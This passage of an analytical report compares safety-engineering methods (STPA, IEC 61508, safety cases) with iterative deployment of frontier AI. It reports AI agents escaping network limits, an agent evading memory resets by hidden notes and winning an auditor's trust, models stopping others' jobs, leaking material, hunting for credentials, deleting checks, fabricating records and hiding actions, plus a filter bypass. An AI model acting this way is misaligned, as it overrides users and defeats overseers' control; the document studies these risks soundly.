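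In remarks quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he says AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also says that before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching.

The failures he cites also happened before any release. One was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out together. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the company's network settings, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. An analysis finished the day before a launch would have come too late for either incident. His argument therefore requires analysis before a capable model runs with tools, much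 earlier than release.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that autumn. But it paused training after a model had already got out, which is the pattern Robinson objects to.

### Why safety engineers distrust testing alone

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has made the fullest case for analysis over testing. In 1993 she and Clark Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its manufacturer had removed the protective circuits used in an earlier model, the Therac-20, and relied on software instead. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing and use in the field had reduced them. The Therac-20 had one of the same errors, but its circuits had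 stopped the error from hurting anyone, so its years of safe use did not show whether the software would be safe without them.

Leveson concluded that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any one part. A system can kill someone even when every part does what its designers asked. She traces most accidents involving software to wrong or missing requirements, in code that did what its programmers intended. Testing a program against its requirements can't reveal that one is missing.

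Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied Nancy Leveson's work on system safety to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that harm comes from interactions among software, users and organisations, so engineers have to analyse an AI system in the setting where people will use it. Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on the safety of software for drones and nuclear plants, led a hazard analysis of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in 2022. A year later, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, she argued that AI developers use the word "safety" differently from engineers, and that a risk assessment has to start from a defined operating environment.

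### The safety-critical sequence

IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, describes the engineers' whole method. The standards for railway signalling and car electronics adapt it. Engineers might use IEC 61508, for example, to build an automatic shutdown system for a chemical reactor.

They first define the system and its use by writing down which chemicals the reactor will hold, at what temperatures and pressures, who works nearby, and which dangers the shutdown system will not deal with. Then they look for hazards. In one common method, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe with a list of guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and asks what would happen if there were more pressure at one point or if the flow reversed at another. The team might find that the vessel could burst if the cooling failed or an operator added too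 much of one ingredient.

Each hazard leads to requirements that a tester can check, for instance that the feed valve must close within two seconds of the pressure passing a set limit. The engineers also work out how reliable the system must be. If the pressure would pass the limit once in ten years, and a separate relief valve would fail to relieve it one time in 100, the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years without a shutdown system (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). If the regulator will tolerate one burst in 100,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 100 times the plant needs it. In IEC 61508 that is the second of four safety integrity levels, and the level determines how strict the later work must be.

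The engineers design the system only once the safety requirements have been derived from the hazards. They follow the V-model, which ends with tests of the finished system on the plant against those requirements. People who had no part in the design then assess the work, and at the highest level they must come from a separate organisation. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, similarly requires developers to be able to trace each requirement through the code to the test that checks it.

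The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case for a reactor, the top claim might be that it is safe to run with particular chemicals at particular pressures. That claim rests on claims that the engineers have dealt with each hazard, which in turn rest on test results and calculations.

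When anything changes, the engineers have to reopen the case, work out which earlier conclusions the change affects, and return to the stage where they reached them. A new valve may affect one requirement, but further training of a model may affect any of them, so this rule would constrain a frontier developer more than any other part of the sequence would.

The tests in this sequence come from the requirements, which come from the hazards. Frontier developers' evaluations are less closely tied to hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting but no systematic method for finding hazards. OpenAI has since written that it models systemic risks and uses the results to decide how to evaluate those risks before deployment, which is a step towards deriving tests from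 hazards.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Examining a plant pipe by pipe suits systems whose parts have fixed functions. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems in which people, software and machines control one another. She and John Thomas published a handbook for it in 2018, and engineers in aviation, car making, railways and defence use the method.

STPA describes a system as a set of controllers, each of which can be a person, a team or a program. A controller issues commands, called control actions, to a process and gets feedback from it. It acts on its process model, which is its picture of the state of that process, even when the picture is wrong.

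An STPA analysis has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions outside it. They turn each hazard into a constraint, so "the agent sends secret data to outsiders" becomes "the agent must not send secret data to outsiders". Second, they draw the control structure, showing who commands what and which feedback comes back. Third, they ask how each control action could cause a hazard if the controller failed to give it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continued it for too long or too short a time. Fourth, they ask why a sensible controller would do any of these things. The answers are loss scenarios, from which the analysts derive the requirements.

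### An illustrative example: approving a release

At a hypothetical frontier developer, a release committee decides when a model goes on sale. The loss to prevent is serious harm from a cyberattack carried out with the model. The hazard is public access to a model with abilities its safeguards don't cover. The committee is the controller, "approve release" is the control action, and the evaluation team's report is the feedback.

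| How the action could go wrong | Unsafe case for "approve release" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee holds back a version that repairs a dangerous flaw, so the flawed version stays in use |
| Given | The committee approves a model on the basis of tests of an earlier checkpoint |
| Wrong time or order | The committee approves before red-teamers have attacked the final safeguards |
| Lasts too long | The approval stays in force after the developer connects the model to new tools |

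An approval may, for example, be based on an earlier checkpoint. The evaluation team tests a checkpoint and correctly reports that its hacking ability is below the capability threshold. The training team then runs ten more days of reinforcement learning because the model refuses too many harmless requests, and this unintentionally improves its hacking. The evaluation report refers to the model by its product name, so the committee believes that the tested model is the one awaiting release. It approves the release with safeguards built for the weaker version.

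In this scenario, the evaluators measured correctly and the committee followed the evidence it had. The fault is in the design of the feedback process, which did not alert the committee that the model had changed. More evaluations of the early checkpoint would not have helped.

The analysts can derive two requirements. First, the release system must block any model whose files do not match the digital fingerprint recorded in the evaluation report, which a tester can check by submitting a mismatched model. Second, if training continues after the tests, the developer must either repeat the tests that bear on a capability threshold or have someone outside the training team explain in writing why the old results still hold.

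The fingerprint check takes little effort, and a developer could reuse it for every later model. Repeating the tests takes up days of the review window. It also gives the training team a reason to avoid late changes, including ones that would make the model safer, and avoiding those could lead to the first unsafe case in the table. The analysts would then have to repeat their analysis, and might allow a shorter set of tests for urgent fixes.

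OpenAI's assurance that the o3 checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the released model raises the same issue. A committee working under these requirements would need to know who established that and how.

### What the studies of frontier AI found

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal its code. He took the scenario from an existing safety case sketch, which included a less capable model to monitor the agent, human auditors and a layer of software that passes work between them. He listed 18 hazards and followed one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, through four of the unsafe actions he found.

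In one of his scenarios, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because research managers want the work finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, a bug prevents the software from resetting the agent's memory between tasks, and nothing checks that the reset worked. Even if it did, the agent could get round it by hiding notes in files it has permission to edit. In the last scenario, the agent gradually persuades a human auditor to trust it. A test of the model alone could measure how persuasive it is, but could not show that the company always assigns the same auditor to the agent.

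Mylius did not compare STPA with another method on the same problem, and he says the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. A thoughtful security team might have come up with all four scenarios in an afternoon. His better argument is that asking the same questions about every control action lets a team say where it has looked, which a workshop does not.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to a similar case, a coding agent that a frontier developer's own staff use. The paper reconstructed a typical developer from public documents. One method, which is related to STPA and meant for early designs, checks whether a planned system of control is complete. It produced about 50 items. The public frameworks identified who could widen a model's deployment but not who could narrow it. They also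 described four control actions, including pausing a model and reporting incidents, without specifying who carries them out. The developers may well have assigned these responsibilities internally.

Their STPA focused on timing. An overseer may correctly decide to shut an agent down but give the command after the damage is done, because the alert sat in a queue or approval took too long.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find problems that build up while everyone does their job acceptably. In one pattern found this way, which closely resembles the committee example, a developer replaces the model behind an internal tool overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model's behaviour. In another, a reviewer reads an agent's code alongside the agent's explanation of it, and ends up checking whether the two match instead of whether the code is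 safe.

The redundancy Robinson calls for only helps if the safeguards fail separately. But one group in the company sets the permissions, the review rules and the alert levels, and the same pressure to get work done pushes it to relax all of them gradually. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses came from a shared cause, the pair would miss about one in 900. Nuclear engineers routinely analyse shared causes of failure, and frontier developers would have to do the same before they could claim much benefit from adding safeguards.

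Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how developers are supposed to operate, and have no evidence that these patterns occur in practice. They used a language model to suggest many of the scenarios, and they warn that other analysts would draw the system differently. The functional resonance method assumes that everyone is trying to do good work, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

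The best figure for the effort involved comes from outside AI, in a Google pilot cited by Mylius. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and correcting these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Five months is about three of OpenAI's recent release cycles, but the control structure changes much less between releases than the model does, so most of the work would carry over. For a first trial at an AI company, Mylius suggests assigning one or two people to a single threat, with a few weeks of training for someone who already works in system safety.

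### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI moved some way towards this view on 29 September 2026, when it published its guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. It called these cases an "aspirational north star" but doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines rest on aligning the model during training, containing it and monitoring it. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for each training run, and each of them can veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also keep records of the agents' activity that the agents can't alter, and limit how often a model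 may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The guidelines address the deadline that Robinson's examples point to by putting the analysis before the run, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption would put the company far ahead of where it was. He still distrusts arguments that work by listing risks, and doubts that everything on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it.

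The staged reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November cover release. At each stage, the company judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. OpenAI conceded that the new requirements slow its releases. It also has teams of its strongest models attack the sealed environments where it trains models, which tests the containment against the kind of model it has to contain.

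OpenAI has also shortened one of the delays that worried Carlucci and colleagues. Its new "Control Room" can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command, IT之家 reports. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, its monitors aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Even within these limits, an agent could act for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. Most of the remaining delay is in the procedure for raising and checking alerts.

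The independent assessment that IEC 61508 calls for began on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a six-person team inside the company for four months. The team will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against the company, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Claims of this kind sit near the top of a safety case, so a finding against any one of them would weaken the whole argument.

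OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo's access is narrower than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Because Apollo's assessment will last about two release cycles, readers can learn more from it about OpenAI's methods than about whether any one model should have been released.

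### A system without a complete specification

Critics of this view can accept everything above about reactors and still say that the sequence can't start for a general-purpose model, because it has neither a bounded use nor precise requirements. For example, "the model must not help with cyberattacks" is imprecise because a company testing its own defences and a criminal may send the same request, so a tester can't mark the answer right or wrong without knowing who asked.

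Robinson concedes part of this. He told NPR that people won't be able to tell a system more capable than themselves exactly what to do, and will need it to want to do the right thing. No existing standard covers that, so he asks for new science as well as the expertise of other industries.

Khlaaf's answer is to limit how a model may be used. Makers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. This gives them a finite set of situations to analyse. A frontier developer could do the same by approving a model for, say, writing code in a sealed workspace for known customers, and analysing it again before allowing other uses. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve medicines for particular conditions after trials, even if nobody fully understands the medicines. This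 answer is sound but expensive, because the wide range of uses is much of what customers pay for. It also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then use them for anything.

With STPA, developers can instead specify the system around the model and treat the model as an untrusted component. Engineers often do this with components they can't analyse. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct software faults at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. A tester can check the constraint that an agent must not send secret data to outsiders, whatever the agent's task. The approach works best for internal deployment, where the company controls the network, the files and the review process. After a public release, customers connect the model to tools the developer has never seen, and much of the system is outside the developer's control.

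Even inside the company, a capable model differs from a component such as a valve because it can look for gaps in safety rules. The model that got out in September found a weakness in OpenAI's network settings that the company's engineers had missed. Analysts can include such behaviour in a loss scenario, but they can't be confident of having thought of every route a capable model might find.

Safety engineers conclude from this that a company which can't say what its system must do has no grounds for selling it, and they would put the burden of proof on the company. Their critics reply that by this standard nobody could have released any general-purpose model, including many that have done little harm. Robinson's distinction between chatbots and agents allows for a middle position, in which the burden grows with what a model can do without supervision. Someone would still have to decide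 where the heavier burden starts, and capability thresholds are currently the only tool for that.

### Whether a safety case would claim too much

Another objection comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are more worried about AI than the safety engineers are. The institute calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, and these researchers think the evidence doesn't justify the confidence expressed in existing safety frameworks. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that an evaluation can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In *Declare and Justify*, from the same year, they write that a developer can treat a low score as reassuring only if it assumes that it has thought of every serious threat, that its test tasks stand in well for the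 real ones, and that its testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions.

If that is right, a safety case could make matters worse by making weak evidence look official. This has happened in aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. Regulators also certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

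The engineers answer that people did the analysis badly for both aircraft. They add that an assessor can go through a case claim by claim, unlike a general assurance, and find a hazard that nobody closed. This defence depends on the assessor being able to refuse. Robinson's old employer now has outside assessors, but its own managers hold the vetoes over training runs.

Mylius responds to a milder version of the objection, from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who argued in 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to produce cases offering high assurance, because it would be too hard to secure their models and rule out deception by them. Mylius replies that a developer that releases anyway would still make better decisions if it had a list of loss scenarios. This is a good reason to do the analysis, but it is a much weaker claim than Robinson's, since it could be true even if the analysis couldn't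 show a release to be safe.

Barnett and Thiergart agree with the safety engineers that developers should state their assumptions and defend them to a regulator, as a good safety case does. Unlike the engineers, they think many of those assumptions would fail. Regulation should then, in their view, require development to stop. Robinson's demand for new science before companies build significantly more capable systems would have much the same effect until that science exists.

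## The view that releasing in small steps teaches what analysis cannot

Robinson blames OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment for the company's periodic failures. The policy rests on a view of how AI improves, which OpenAI explained in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. Ordinary models would then offer little preparation for it, and a developer could only practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It concludes that the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

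OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing early and often. It learns how people misuse a model and what goes wrong, society gets time to adjust, and people enjoy the benefits sooner. The third reason favors releasing a model but isn't evidence that the release is safe. OpenAI doesn't propose to drop testing, and it describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. If the risks became unacceptable, it might limit a model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model developed.

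### The premises

If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, reviewers who read 10,000 test conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. At ten million public conversations a day, it happens about 100 times a day. Users also do things that no tester thought of, as the first users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed within days of its release.

The argument for releasing in steps can be set out like this:

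1. Some failures appear only in real use, however carefully the developer tests beforehand.
2. Each release is a small step beyond the last, so a new failure can do only limited harm.
3. Somebody notices the failures.
4. The developer can reverse them, or other people can adapt, before the next step.
5. A series of small releases therefore does less harm than one large release after a long wait.

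Few critics dispute that real use reveals new failures, but a release can be informative and still do serious harm. The argument that releasing is safe assumes that the steps are small, that somebody notices the failures, and that they can be reversed.

Each step has to be a small increase in the worst harm a model can do, which may grow faster than its average test score. In the example, a developer that takes a week to notice and fix the fault will have let it happen about 700 times. Most people would accept that if the fault were a wrong date, but not if it were a working attack on a hospital's computers.

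Whether a developer notices a failure depends partly on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can study how people use it and can shut it down. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, therefore thinks a developer that keeps control of its model can responsibly move much faster than one that publishes the weights. Even with that control, a developer can miss failures, because criminals don't report successful misuse and mistakes are harder to find when a model hides them.

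### Narayanan and Kapoor on the setting of use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour defences after release, but for a different reason. In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argued that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. The text may be identical to a genuine message from a bank, and the harm comes from the link and the sender. Testing the model therefore can't settle whether such an email is harmful, and a model trained to refuse to write such emails would refuse the bank as well.

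An email filter can scan a link, a browser can warn that a site is fake, and a bank can query an odd payment. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be in systems like these. They would test a model mainly to find out how much it adds to what people can already do, and to give defenders early warning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how organisations work, and expect society to have time to get better at absorbing failures.

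Leveson and Dobbe agree that safety depends on the whole system, but conclude that engineers should analyse that system before anyone uses it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every setting, because customers find new uses for the model after release. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the better argument here, at least for ordinary misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when there are few defences beyond the model itself. A bank can stop a payment, but no one is similarly placed to stop a skilled group that has a workable design for a new pathogen. The argument also assumes that a model's setting stays the same, whereas an agent that finds a gap in its network restrictions has changed its own setting. Models can also now reach people very fast. Anthropic described one that had been on sale for three days as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.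 Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that having access to a model isn't the same as relying on it to run a power plant, but an attacker needs only access.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's 2025 statement cites the company's own handling of GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared misuse. *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the plan as leaving time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

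Releasing the models in stages let OpenAI stop if problems appeared. In August, it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the largest version. Cornell University researchers meanwhile asked people how believable they found the models' writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the one before it 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest. When it did, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

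OpenAI had less control over the timing than this suggests. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers copied GPT-2 in whole or in part during those months. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academics thought the danger was overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

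In 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who took part in the 2019 discussions and later led the company's policy research, objected that this belief had played no part. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment. He was more worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it held anything back in future.

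Both sides can claim the case because OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months while releasing it in stages. This can be seen as guarding against a harm that never came, or as iterative deployment working as intended. The lack of misuse doesn't settle which view is right, since it would be expected whether GPT-2 was harmless or posed a real but modest danger. Mowshowitz's defence is that the worries look silly only in hindsight, and that staging let OpenAI test whether the model was harmless while it could still turn it off. This is nearly right, except that OpenAI could only hold back the next version. It couldn't recall the versions it had published, because anyone could keep a copy.

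Brundage has the stronger historical argument, since the August plan shows that OpenAI made each release depend on the one before. But GPT-2 is a weak test of the policy OpenAI follows now. Nothing went badly wrong, so the case provides little evidence about noticing or reversing failures. The steps were also small because OpenAI already had the largest version and could choose to publish models that were each two to three times the size of the last. A developer training a new frontier model can't know how big the step is until the model exists.

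### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In early 2026, Anthropic discovered that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a larger jump in ability than most earlier releases brought. The company decided not to sell the model to the public, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, compared this to OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2.

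| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Opened an early Mythos Preview to internal use | Its own staff |
| 7 April | Announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Mid-April | Released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model with new cyberattack filters | The public |
| 2 June | Expanded Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Released Claude Fable 5 with filters, and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer | The public (Fable 5); selected organisations (Mythos 5) |
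| 12 June | Suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 1 July | Restored Fable 5 with a stricter filter | The public |

The limited stage gave defenders a head start on repairing their software, and Anthropic wanted its findings to inform later releases and their safeguards. Anthropic separately released Opus 4.7, a weaker model, with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests, to see how the filters held up in real use before relying on them for a stronger model. In effect, it tested the dangerous ability with a few trusted users and the filters with everybody, instead of testing both in one large release.

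Anthropic learned from its partners that repair had become the slow part of security work, which no test of the model would have shown. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and the maintainers had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in this software. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were serious.

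These figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the danger from a hacking model depends heavily on how fast other people fix their software. The figures also show that such defences can be much slower than the release cycle. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and OpenAI released its first Critical model three months after that forecast.

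Outsiders can't fully check what Anthropic learned. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before the repairs reach users. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck couldn't reconcile Anthropic's public ledger of flaws with the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed.

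Anthropic could learn little from its Glasswing partners about whether its filters would stop criminals, because the partners weren't trying to misuse the model. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic later added that it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, but outsiders can't learn from either statement what changed in the week before release.

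Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. When someone asks Fable 5 about cyberattacks, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, a filter passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so the June release was a small step in ability, but it expanded access from about 200 organisations to the general public.

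Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent such techniques altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale, and it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks.

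Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users objected after the public release, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. No evaluation of the model would have found this problem, because it wasn't a technical fault.

The other correction was much more disruptive. Amazon researchers reported that they had got past the filters and had Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried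 could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before, and the government lifted its order on 30 June.

A supporter of small steps can point out that outsiders found a weakness and Anthropic repaired it in under three weeks. But by Anthropic's account the weakness was minor, so the repair was not a hard test. Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the order. In its protest, Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over such a narrow bypass became the general standard, it would halt new releases by every frontier developer. It then promised to give the government earlier access so it could test models and their safeguards before release,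 so one lesson Anthropic drew from releasing was to do more analysis first.

The limited stage has become a lasting arrangement. By November 2026 the public could use Fable 5.2, but Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer filters, for vetted organisations.

### Large jumps and use inside the company

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. Frequent releases don't guarantee small changes in ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got through AISI's Zero Energy network, which its predecessor never did. Mowshowitz worries about jumps that make the previous model's precautions useless, and thinks iterative deployment is sound only if the developer uses it partly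 to work out when to stop.

A developer can respond to a large jump in capability by limiting the number of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works fairly well against misuse, because the developer can choose users it trusts. It helps less when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because that danger begins with the first users, who are usually the developer's staff.

Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview six weeks before the Glasswing partners did. The company had seen how capable the model was becoming, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it as an agent on company systems. The reviewers ran about a dozen sets of tests at once, including a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead.

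The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When asked to stop one evaluation job, the model shut down everyone's similar jobs. It also published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes, and searched computer memory for passwords and keys it hadn't been given. In rare cases it hid what it had done. Anthropic wrote that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff. It changed the training in response and reports seeing no such severe misbehaviour in the final version.

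The incidents support OpenAI's claim that real use reveals what a review misses. But OpenAI's argument also relies on outsiders noticing problems and society adjusting to them, and few people outside Anthropic could use the model during those six weeks. The systems at risk also included some that Anthropic uses to build and test its models. Robinson's examples are similar, since both of OpenAI's break-outs involved models the public had never used.

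The incidents are weaker evidence that analysis could not have found the problem. Anthropic's reviewers had one day, and afterwards they concluded that the deadline had led them to focus on blatant failures and that their automated tests couldn't imitate the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. They plan rehearsals on earlier checkpoints and more tests inside the tools that staff use. A hazard analysis might also have caught some of this without estimating how often the model misbehaves. "The agent stops more jobs than the user asked" is an obvious entry in an STPA table, and a rule that each user's agent can stop only that user's jobs would have prevented the shutdown.

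## The view that safety analysis can be made fast enough

Anthropic's plan to rehearse its reviews on earlier checkpoints fits a third view. Its supporters agree with Robinson that analysis should come before use, but they accept that new models will keep arriving every few weeks. They think a developer can manage both if it does all the work that doesn't need the finished model outside the review window. Hardly anyone defends the whole approach in one place. Its parts come from developers' own documents, risk management specialists, and engineers who have tried to write safety-critical software in short cycles.

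### Automated evaluation suites

OpenAI explained its version of this view in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company was releasing new versions of its models faster and needed evaluations it could repeat at the same pace. It built a growing set of automated evaluations and kept slower "deep dives" by experts, partly to check that the automated evaluations measure the right things.

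Developers can speed up safety analysis by reusing evaluations. Suppose a team spends 12 weeks building a set of hacking tasks and a program to grade them, and running the set on a new checkpoint takes a day. If the team uses the set for eight releases, the building work averages a week and a half per release, and none of it has to happen during the review window. The team can also run the set during training, when a bad result is easier to act on.

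A test suite can grow from one model to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", AI systems that use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the suite, staff confirm the finding and build a fixed test for it.

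Test suites also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's models broke through AISI's Zero Energy network the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A set of tasks that can be used for only one release, instead of the eight in the example above, saves no labour.

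Fixed tests are weakest on failures that nobody has seen yet. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour only after the incidents, including a hacking puzzle with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution. These tests should catch a repeat.

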